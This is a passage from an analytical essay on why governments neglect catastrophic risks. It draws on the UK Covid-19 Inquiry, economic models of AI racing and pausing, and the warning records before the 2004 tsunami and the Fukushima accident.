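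Hugo Keith, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's lawyer, suggested at the start that planning for a no-deal Brexit, known as Operation Yellowhammer, had "crowded out and prevented" pandemic work, The Independent reported. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from the pandemic exercise Cygnus remained incomplete, but the Inquiry later found that the work would have missed its deadline "whether Operation Yellowhammer intervened or not". Many of the lessons repeated those of exercises over the previous decade. The Inquiry also blamed bureaucracy and the loss of experience when staff moved on. It concluded that the country would have been far better prepared if governments had acted on the lessons of past exercises.

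The paused plans left out some of the protection that Covid-19 called for. Public Health England had never planned for mass testing or contact tracing. The health department had also paused a study of quarantine methods in East Asia, which was still on hold in 2020. It had done so in a "workload prioritisation exercise" that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* does not link to Brexit. Without Yellowhammer, care homes might have been better prepared, but Britain would probably still have lacked a mass testing system.

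Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that no-deal planning had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and had built up stocks of critical medicines. According to a health department statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the department's emergency teams grew to as many as 50 people for Yellowhammer and later 90 for Covid-19. Preparing for one emergency can help with another when both threaten the same supplies. An AI catastrophe has less in common with a customs crisis than a pandemic does, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

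The no-deal case was extreme, but a senior official told the Inquiry that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to reprioritise. The frequency of emergencies supports the crowding-out explanation but also makes it harder to test, because there is always some urgent business to blame for neglect. The British case is fairly good evidence because the documents show what officials stopped and why. To make the same argument about AI, we would need records of AI safety work that officials set aside for something more urgent.

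### When it is rational to leave a catastrophe out

Even if Reed's choice was wrong about pandemics, it could still have followed a sound principle. Governments face several possible catastrophes, and *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that they shouldn't necessarily avert every one that passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would reduce it from 1 to 0.25. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at the later date. Well-being follows the same formula as for the more risk-averse person in Jones's work on AI and growth, so the aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

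1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | 4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe if they treated the other as a given. Each project costs 35%, so each passes the test on its own, but the best choice is to avert exactly one. Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. They would then give up only 33% of what they have left to avert the second catastrophe, which is less than the 35% it would cost.

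Martin and Pindyck also built a fuller model in which catastrophes strike at random and can recur. If society is going to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 as well only if:

B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

The more valuable it is to avert one catastrophe, the higher the ratio of benefit to cost must be to justify averting a second, with both measured in well-being instead of money. In one example, people would give up 60% of consumption to avert the first catastrophe and 20% to avert the second, and averting the second would cost only 10% of consumption. With fairly high risk aversion, the second project's ratio is about 2.4, but it would need to exceed 6.25. Society should therefore accept the second danger, even though averting it seems to be worth twice what it costs.

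Small projects can also crowd one another out when there are many of them. Suppose society faces many dangers, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. At moderate risk aversion, Martin and Pindyck find that society should stop after averting 17 of them, having given up about 23% of its consumption. They also describe a case with three catastrophes in which the best choice is to avert the two lesser ones and leave the worst.

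This is the strongest argument that some crowding out is rational, but it does little to justify governments' neglect of AI, because it matters only when the total cost is large enough to make people noticeably poorer. A budget of $100 million a year for CAISI would be about 0.0003% of American GDP, and Shulman and Thornley's whole package, including pandemics, about 0.1%. For sums this small, Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary rule that a project is worth doing if its benefits exceed its costs. Their argument applies much more strongly to Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP.

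Other dangers can make averting an AI catastrophe more valuable. In the two-catastrophe example, people would give up 33% of consumption to avert a catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40% if a second one were also coming, because losses hurt more when people already expect to be poor. A government that was spending heavily on pandemics and nuclear safety might have a reason to spend less on AI, but one that neglects all three has no such reason. The model treats a catastrophe as a fall in consumption that people live through, so it doesn't apply directly to extinction.

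Martin and Pindyck's argument is about money, but a minister's time may be scarcer. She could reasonably set AI catastrophe aside if she had compared it with the other dangers and found better uses for her time. In the British case, officials made some comparison but did not have to publish one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments report at least every three years on the costs and benefits of accepting or reducing each major risk. Such a report would at least show whether a government had set a danger aside on purpose.

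### Whether worry is a fixed quantity

Crowding out could also begin with voters. Some psychologists argue that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Studies after the 2008 recession seemed to show economic worries reducing concern about climate change in this way.

Covid-19 provided a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country was still under fairly strict lockdown. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures, three of which did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. In 2020, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world,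 while 33% chose Covid-19.

Public discussion changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million British tweets. The share that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. People seem to have discussed climate change less without deciding that it mattered less.

A third of the survey's original respondents did not return for the second round, and large climate protests between the rounds may have offset some effect of the pandemic. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* acknowledges that other evidence is mixed, and cites studies in which climate worry fell during Covid-19 and during armed conflicts. In *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, by contrast, people who were more emotionally affected by the pandemic also perceived greater risks from climate change, though this may only mean that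 anxious people worry about both.

The fall in discussion may matter more to governments than the stable concern. A politician who hears nothing about a danger for six months has little reason to put it ahead of something voters mention every day, even if those voters would still call the danger serious in a survey.

### Warnings of AI catastrophe and present harms

A similar dispute divides people who worry about AI. Some critics say warnings of catastrophe distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

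In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated possible outcomes of AI.

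The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In the first, the headlines slightly raised the rating of AI's ability to cause present harms.

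The essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* cites this study to argue that concern about one AI danger tends to go with concern about others. The experiments give good evidence against a large distraction effect, but only weak evidence that one worry increases the other. They measured opinions after only one set of headlines. A legislature with time for only one AI bill may still have to choose which danger to address, even if its voters worry about both.

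Present harms would have an advantage in that choice. People in every group in the third experiment considered them more likely than a catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. A politician who follows voters' concerns could therefore spend a lot of time on AI but very little of it on catastrophe.

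## The case that the gains from leading in AI outweigh the feared loss

A government could give AI catastrophe plenty of attention and still refuse to slow down, because it expects large gains from leading in AI.

People who hold this view argue that the leading country could make large gains within a few years, with a richer economy and better weapons than its rivals. The catastrophe may never happen, and if it does, it will hit every country no matter which one caused it. A country that slows down alone therefore loses its lead but still faces much of the danger, since a rival can build the same systems a little later. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarizes a debate in which one team argued that falling behind in technology was the most dangerous risk of all.

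Restraint can be worth much less if a rival keeps advancing. Suppose the imaginary country's measure would be worth $10 trillion, but a rival's progress undoes four-fifths of what it achieves. The measure is then worth only $2 trillion, and the country has a reason to refuse it if racing would gain more than that.

### American and Chinese statements

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs in such technologies could "reshape the global balance of power", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

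In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed an AI strategy for the armed forces. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes its instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This applies the race argument to how fast the military adopts AI, not to how fast companies build more powerful systems. Officials do put some weight on keeping control, as a later national security memo requires military AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

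On 13 September 2026, a day after the head of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, Trump rejected the idea. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He granted that the authorities could set guardrails, but claimed that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating dangers that would never materialize. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also argued that winning would help address the risks.

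Only the remark about winning concerns the gain from leading. If Trump thinks the dangers will never materialize, even a small gain would justify racing. If he thinks winning makes AI safer, he sees no conflict between winning and safety. His refusal is therefore fairly weak evidence that the gain from leading outweighs a feared loss, because he did not say he would accept a real chance of catastrophe in exchange for the lead. Hegseth comes closer to saying this in his memo, where he acknowledges that speed carries a risk and accepts it.

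Chinese documents describe the goal somewhat differently. In 2017 China's State Council set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for self-reliance in the technology. Official documents may not reveal a government's real intentions, and self-reliance is also a way of competing. But if China mainly wants to use AI widely, the United States may have more room to slow the development of its most advanced systems than American leaders suggest.

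### Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when rival AI developers would restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. Their model has two developers, each of which can choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed) and change it at any time. A developer's capability is the sum of its past progress.

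Safety, which includes technical research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than full speed. There is no danger unless a developer gets ahead of safety. A disaster can then strike at any moment, and the danger can grow as the gap between capability and safety widens. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

Until then, a developer's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both race, each developer's profits grow by α − β a year. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow by only g(α − β) a year, but there is no danger.

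Suppose the danger is the same however far capability runs ahead, with a yearly hazard h, and the developers discount at a rate r. Starting level with each other and with safety, each developer's future profits are worth this many years of current profit:

racing: 1 ÷ [r + h − (α − β)]

pacing: 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]

Pacing is worth more when:

h > (1 − g)(α − β)

If safety moves at half of full speed and joint progress raises profits by 10% a year, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 10%, or 5%. Both developers are then better off pacing if the yearly hazard exceeds 5%, and indifferent if it is exactly 5%. The discount rate cancels out of this comparison.

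A hazard of 5% a year adds up to roughly a 40% chance of disaster within a decade. Hinton's estimate is only about 1% a year, so the two developers in this example could accept it and still prefer to race, even if they could make a binding agreement to slow down. But they would be counting only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain if developers also care about the harm to everyone else.

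### Why both may race when both would rather pace

This comparison shows what the two developers would choose together. Equilibrium is a stricter condition, which requires that neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose α is 14% and β is 4%. If both developers slow to half speed, each gives up 5 percentage points of profit growth. A developer that slows alone gives up 7 points, half of α, because its rival has not slowed too. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 7%. The table assumes a discount rate of 12% and gives values in years of current profit.

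| Yearly hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20.0 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 6% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 8% | 10.0 | 14.3 | Pacing only |

At 6%, both developers would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both will. At 8%, a developer in the lead would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the most advanced system.

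Even the pacing strategy doesn't always lead to restraint. If capability is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up means years of lost growth while the danger remains, so both developers keep racing.

When the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the 5% and 7% cutoffs. It matters when the danger grows with the gap, because racing is then fairly safe at first and an impatient developer gives the more dangerous later years little weight. Suppose the yearly hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.75 percentage points for each year of racing. At a 12% discount rate, racing is worth 12.1 and pacing 14.3, so either can be an equilibrium. At 20%, racing is worth 7.0 and pacing 6.7, so permanent pacing is impossible.

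Impatience also matters when the hazard is constant but low. With a 3% hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's proof that the developers race forever in every equilibrium requires a discount rate above about 18%. At lower discount rates, permanent pacing is still impossible, but the proof does not rule out more complicated patterns of slowing down and speeding up.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when developers see each other's progress only once a new model is deployed, because one that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. With a 5.5% hazard and the other numbers unchanged, developers can sustain pacing if the delay between building a model and deploying it is no more than about four years, but with a 5.1% hazard the limit falls to about nine months.

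*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), found that when each developer doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With good monitoring, each would rather stop after confirming that the other has.

### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh treat the players as profit-maximizing companies, and only suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. In a catastrophe, a state would lose its citizens' lives as well as their income, so it should be willing to slow down at a much lower risk than a company would.

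But states may also care more about relative position, which makes the trap worse in the model. Suppose β is 12% instead of 4%, so that a rival's progress cancels most of the benefit of one's own. Joint progress then raises each side's payoff by only 2% a year, and both sides prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds 1%. Racing is still an equilibrium up to a hazard of 7%, because a side that slows down alone loses as much as before. Between 1% and 7%, then, both sides can keep racing even though both would prefer pacing.

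Free-riding on another country's restraint adds to the problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of free-riding among three companies that develop AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they raced, they would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set one research speed to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

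Each company ignores two-thirds of the danger its own speed creates, because that part falls on the other two companies. It also wants to arrive first and win the market. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the desire to win and the rest to free-riding. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the desire to win accounts for only 44%. The model can't show that companies race for these reasons, because Gan sets the strength of the contest to produce the speed he assumes. But it suggests that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three, since the others slow down only part of the way.

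### Whether a shared danger deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a catastrophe that would ruin every country won't stop them from racing to deploy advanced AI, however severe the catastrophe. Suppose advanced AI carries a 30% chance of catastrophe whichever country deploys it first. The country that deploys first has a 70% chance of gaining the benefits of leading and a 30% chance of ruin. The country that waits gets none of those benefits and still has a 30% chance of ruin. Because the risk of ruin is the same either way, making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the decision.

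Tan concludes that smaller AI disasters wouldn't stop the race either, because the winner would still take everything. He proposes making developers liable for the damage or sharing the prize, since a country that expects part of the winner's gains has less reason to go first.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the rival will deploy regardless and that the danger is the same whoever wins. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the second assumption. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work) or pause to make their systems safe. A state that pauses is slower but can still win. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system and ruins both states, a risk that pausing would have removed.

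The result depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with the value of winning. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, one set of their assumptions implies these thresholds:

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

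If winning brings only 70% of that advantage because the loser also benefits, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

The US government officially values a life at $10 million, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion. By this reasoning, racing would make sense for the United States only if winning were worth at least $380 trillion, or about twelve years of national output. If its rival had already paused, winning would have to be worth more than $2,100 trillion. A government that applied its own cost-benefit rules would find it hard to justify racing.

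However, the upper threshold optimistically assumes that a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and therefore of preventing the catastrophe. If it had no chance of winning, pausing alone would not make it safer, and Tan's argument would apply. The threshold of 1.6 is more believable, because a state whose rival has paused can avoid the danger completely by pausing too.

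The two papers therefore differ mainly on whether a state's own choice affects the danger. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival won't stop. He accepts that a large enough loss can make mutual restraint stable when states decide before the race begins, as in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single decision-maker, though they acknowledge that a four-year presidential cycle can favour short-term choices that harm the nation. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

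### How long two countries could keep to a pause

A leading country can slow down for a while without an agreement and still keep its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs about twelve months to catch up, because it had made most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

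A mutual pause could last longer than a unilateral one, because both countries lower their risk without either falling behind. But racing remains an equilibrium, and each country is still tempted to cheat. The pause holds only if each can detect cheating in time to respond, and if the burden of monitoring is no greater than what either gains from cooperating.

The agreement becomes harder to maintain over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A country that cheats in the second year can catch up faster than one that cheats in the first, so preventing later cheating takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the pause can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 32 months, and doubling the cost makes any agreement impossible. The scenario is invented and the results aren't forecasts, but they cast doubt on long pauses such as the one in Plan A,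 a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the United States and China would halt AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

Some people building AI want restraint. More than 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of leading AI companies, as Fudenberg and Koh describe. The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development.

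In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed his position, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported a more controlled pace, according to Anews.

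These calls fit the 6% row of the table, where companies would be better off pacing but don't trust each other to do it. Outside evaluators could help by revealing a company's progress before it deploys a model, which leaves it less time to cheat. Still, a chief executive gives up very little by endorsing a slowdown, and the White House accord that six companies signed later that month sets no limit on speed. Critics also suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established companies from competition. That suspicion applies less to the employees' request for monitoring tools than to rules that new companies would struggle to meet.

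Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Garekar considers major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. If Tan is right, even a serious incident might not lead to either.

### Whether states undervalue the catastrophe or are trapped

A state that races to lead in AI may be giving too little weight to the risk of catastrophe, or it may weigh the risk correctly but believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing. It is hard to tell which from the race itself, because both lead to racing. The two explanations have different implications for measures that would let a country keep its lead.

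A government that feels unable to slow down because of a rival would still want safety measures that don't threaten its lead. Giving CAISI another $90 million a year would not let China overtake the United States, and neither would paying for research on how to verify a pause. A government that feared catastrophe but distrusted its rival would have a particularly strong reason to fund that research, because better monitoring could let it agree to a pause without relying on trust. The gains from leading are therefore hard to use as an explanation for CAISI's $10 million budget. It is better explained by a low estimate of the risk, a lack of attention, or a belief that the money would achieve little.

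Free-riding explains these small budgets somewhat better, because other countries also benefit from safety research. But free-riding would lead smaller countries to leave the work to the largest one, whereas Britain spends several times as much on its institute as the United States does on CAISI. Britain may expect to gain expertise and influence from the spending, or it may take the danger more seriously.

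The trap better explains the refusal to slow development. A president who accepted Hinton's estimate could reasonably fear that a halt would hand the lead to China. But he would also have reason to offer a pause on condition that China accept inspections, and in his September remarks Trump rejected a slowdown without testing whether China would agree to one. Later that month, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, which could provide better evidence if either side offers to limit its most advanced systems and pay for the monitoring.

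## What officials knew before the 2004 tsunami and Fukushima

Outsiders can't yet see the internal papers that would explain why a government refuses to slow down AI development. After a disaster, inquiries and courts often obtain such papers and can establish who received a warning, what that person did with it and why. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident both left fairly good records. Posner listed likely causes of the missing tsunami sirens without testing them, and these records make some testing possible.

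### Warnings about the Indian Ocean

Countries around the Pacific had shared a tsunami warning system since 1968. It was still the world's only regional system when the Indian Ocean tsunami struck on 26 December 2004, according to UN News' *UN promotes efforts to set up tsunami early warning system for Indian Ocean* (2005). The Pacific group had first discussed a system for the southwest Pacific and Indian Ocean at a meeting in Lima in September 1997.

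In July 1998 a tsunami killed more than 2,000 people in Papua New Guinea. Smith Dharmasaroja, a former head of Thailand's meteorological service, then called for a Thai warning system. "I reaffirm that a tsunami is going to occur for sure," he said (Barta, 2005, *His Warning Ignored, Thai Meteorologist Now Plays Key Role*). Villagers on the west coast thought he meant immediately and fled to the hills, and some crashed their vehicles on the way. Tourists checked out of their hotels.

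No wave came, and furious tourism executives and government officials forced Smith into retirement, according to O'Reilly's *2004*, a book chapter on the disaster. VOA's *Thai Meteorologist Returns to Oversee Tsunami Warning System* reports that his critics accused him of scaring away tourists and harming business.

By October 2003 Indonesia had presented a more concrete plan to the Pacific group in Wellington. It proposed to build a national warning system that could later cover neighbouring countries. Indonesia already had 28 seismometers sending data in real time, and 54 tide gauges that it used mainly for mapping the coastline. Australia supported the plan and suggested that the Pacific group extend its own coverage west. Phil Cummins, an earthquake specialist at the government agency Geoscience Australia, often gets the credit for Australia's suggestion. The minutes, published in the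 Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *International Coordination Group for the Tsunami Warning System in the Pacific* (2004), list him as one of five Australian delegates but don't name the delegate who made it.

The group formally recognized "a significant threat from both local and distant tsunamis" in the region, and the minutes record nobody arguing that the danger was too small to bother with. But the secretariat advised that only the commission's governing bodies could redefine the area the group covered. The director of the Pacific warning centre in Hawaii said his staff could detect Indian Ocean earthquakes but would take too long to confirm a tsunami. The delegates therefore set up a working group to study what the region needed, with $5,000 for each of the next two years. It had no member from Thailand, India or Sri Lanka. The delegates left any expansion for possible discussion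 at their next session, in October 2005.

On the day of the tsunami, Thai forecasters knew of the earthquake about an hour before the waves arrived. Fox News' *Thai Predicted Tsunami, No One Listened* reports that they couldn't tell how large the waves would be and hesitated to issue a warning that might harm tourism and anger the government. Smith said they feared blame for a wrong forecast, which Caviola and colleagues also found in their experiments on warnings.

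The 2004 tsunami killed more than 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission. The ASEAN Magazine's *After the Tsunami* reports that about 5,400 of them died in Thailand, which had no tsunami experts at the time.

### What a warning system would have cost

Three weeks later the head of UNESCO, the UN agency that the commission belongs to, estimated that the scientific equipment for an Indian Ocean system would cost about $30 million, plus $1 million to $2 million a year for maintenance (UN News, *UN pushes ahead with plans for global tsunami early warning system*).

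Suppose the equipment lasts 30 years, so that the whole system costs about $3 million a year. Suppose also that a tsunami this large comes only once in 600 years, which is much less often than Posner assumed, and that warnings save one victim in ten. The system then saves 38 lives a year on average, at about $80,000 each:

$3 million ÷ (230,000 ÷ 600 × 0.1) = $78,000

Sirens, evacuation routes and drills would add a lot to this cost. Even at ten times the cost, the system would be far cheaper per life saved than American officials accept, though poorer countries will pay less for small reductions in risk. High cost is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a system. So is a high discount rate, because, as Posner pointed out, a tsunami was as likely in the first year as in any later one.

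The figure of 600 years comes from evidence that nobody had in 2004, so officials can't have ignored it. Geologists who dug on the Thai island of Phra Thong after the disaster found a sheet of sand from an earlier tsunami, and in 2008 they dated it to roughly 550 to 700 years ago. Before 2004, officials knew of Indonesia's long record of destructive tsunamis, including the one from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883, but there was no known case of a large tsunami hitting Thailand.

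On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, close to the centre of the earthquake, people remembered a tsunami that had killed many islanders in 1907. Families had passed down the word *smong*, with the instruction to run for the hills if the ground shakes hard and the sea draws back. In 2004 the waves reached the north of the island within about ten minutes, too soon for a distant warning centre to alert anyone. Only seven of roughly 78,000 islanders died. The Moken, a seafaring people in Thailand, also recognized the signs and escaped.

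Simeulue supports the view that people neglect what they have never experienced, and also shows that a community can stay prepared for nearly a century without a budget. Governments can find it harder to stay prepared. After the disaster, the Thai prime minister recalled Smith to build a warning system, but some years later Smith said it no longer worked, according to PreventionWeb's *Thailand*.

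### What TEPCO knew at Fukushima

At Fukushima the evidence was much more specific. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a private utility, ordered the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1966 and planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, a height based on the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The main buildings of the four reactors at the centre of the accident stood 10 metres above the sea. The dates below come mainly from a 2022 judgment in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* and from TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011).

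| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2002 | The Japan Society of Civil Engineers publishes a method for calculating tsunami heights from past events | TEPCO plans for up to 5.7 metres, raises pumps and makes buildings more watertight |
| July 2002 | A government committee warns that a large tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima | TEPCO leaves its defences unchanged while the engineers' society considers the warning |
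| September 2006 | New safety guidelines cover even "extremely rare" tsunamis | The regulator tells utilities to recheck their plants |
| April 2008 | A TEPCO affiliate uses the 2002 warning to calculate a wave of 15.7 metres | TEPCO studies countermeasures, then asks the engineers' society for more research |
| June 2009 | A government geologist asks a regulatory panel why it has ignored the tsunami of 869 | TEPCO holds that the evidence needs further surveys |
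| 7 March 2011 | TEPCO shows the regulator its higher estimates | The meeting lasts 30 or 40 minutes |

The earthquake struck four days after that meeting. Seawater up to 5.5 metres deep surrounded the reactor buildings and knocked out the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

The Jogan tsunami of 869 flooded the plain around Sendai, north of Fukushima. Geologists had been finding sand it left there since the 1980s. Unlike the deposits in Thailand, this evidence was available before the disaster.

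For the 2002 assessment, the committee counted three tsunami earthquakes of about magnitude 8 along the Japan Trench in roughly 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. That is one every 133 years on average, which gives a chance of about 20% in any 30-year period. The committee couldn't say where along the trench the next would come, so the chance for the stretch off Fukushima was lower. In 2003 it graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, or "slightly low".

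Those doubts gave TEPCO a reason to wait. Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear manager, heard about the 15.7-metre result in June 2008 and approved the plan to consult the engineers' society. His superior Ichiro Takekuro knew of the result by June 2010, and the board never discussed it, according to Japan Report Plus' *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). A spokesman quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* later argued that the calculation had assumed "severe conditions without reasonable wave source models", because no such tsunami was known to have originated off Fukushima. Critics see the consultation as a delaying tactic. *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, says the executives put off measures that the company had already approved internally.

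Asking experts to review a surprising result was reasonable, but running the reactors for nearly three more years without any temporary protection during the review is harder to defend. The society's tsunami committee was also not fully independent, because it included researchers from TEPCO and other utilities.

### The regulator and the Onagawa plant

A commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that both the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The agency did not require protection against this and relied heavily on the industry's expertise when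 it wrote rules.

The commission also found "distortion of risk management at TEPCO" (quoted in International House of Japan, 2026). It thought the company had worried more about lawsuits and forced shutdowns than about harm to the public. The US National Research Council was less severe, but its 2014 report still called the lack of a strong safety culture an important contributing factor.

The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and a wave of about 13 metres hit it. Its reactors shut down safely, and several hundred people from nearby villages took shelter there. Tohoku Electric, another private utility, had built Onagawa nearly 15 metres above the sea, although its early estimates put the likely tsunami at only about 3 metres. Colleagues credit Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who knew the history of the Jogan tsunami, with insisting on the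 extra height.

TEPCO and Tohoku Electric, which owned Onagawa, had the same regulator, the same national politicians and much the same science. Differences between electoral systems or official discount rates therefore can't explain why Onagawa survived and Fukushima Daiichi didn't. Luck played a part, because the earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre and the wave stopped less than a metre below the site. Choosing high ground before building is also much cheaper than putting a wall around a working plant. Onagawa is good evidence that a company could have prepared for more than the rules required, but weaker evidence about what TEPCO should have done in 2008.

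### What the courts decided

Japanese judges have disagreed for years about whether anybody could have foreseen the flood.

| Date | Court and case | Result | Was such a flood foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Fukushima District Court, residents against the state and TEPCO | Both liable | Yes |
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial of three executives | Acquitted | No |
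| September 2020 | Sendai High Court, appeal in the residents' case | State liable | Yes, by the end of 2002 |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court, same case | State not liable | Majority did not decide |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders against former executives | Executives owe ¥13.3 trillion | Yes |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal case | Acquittals final | No |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' case | Award overturned | No |

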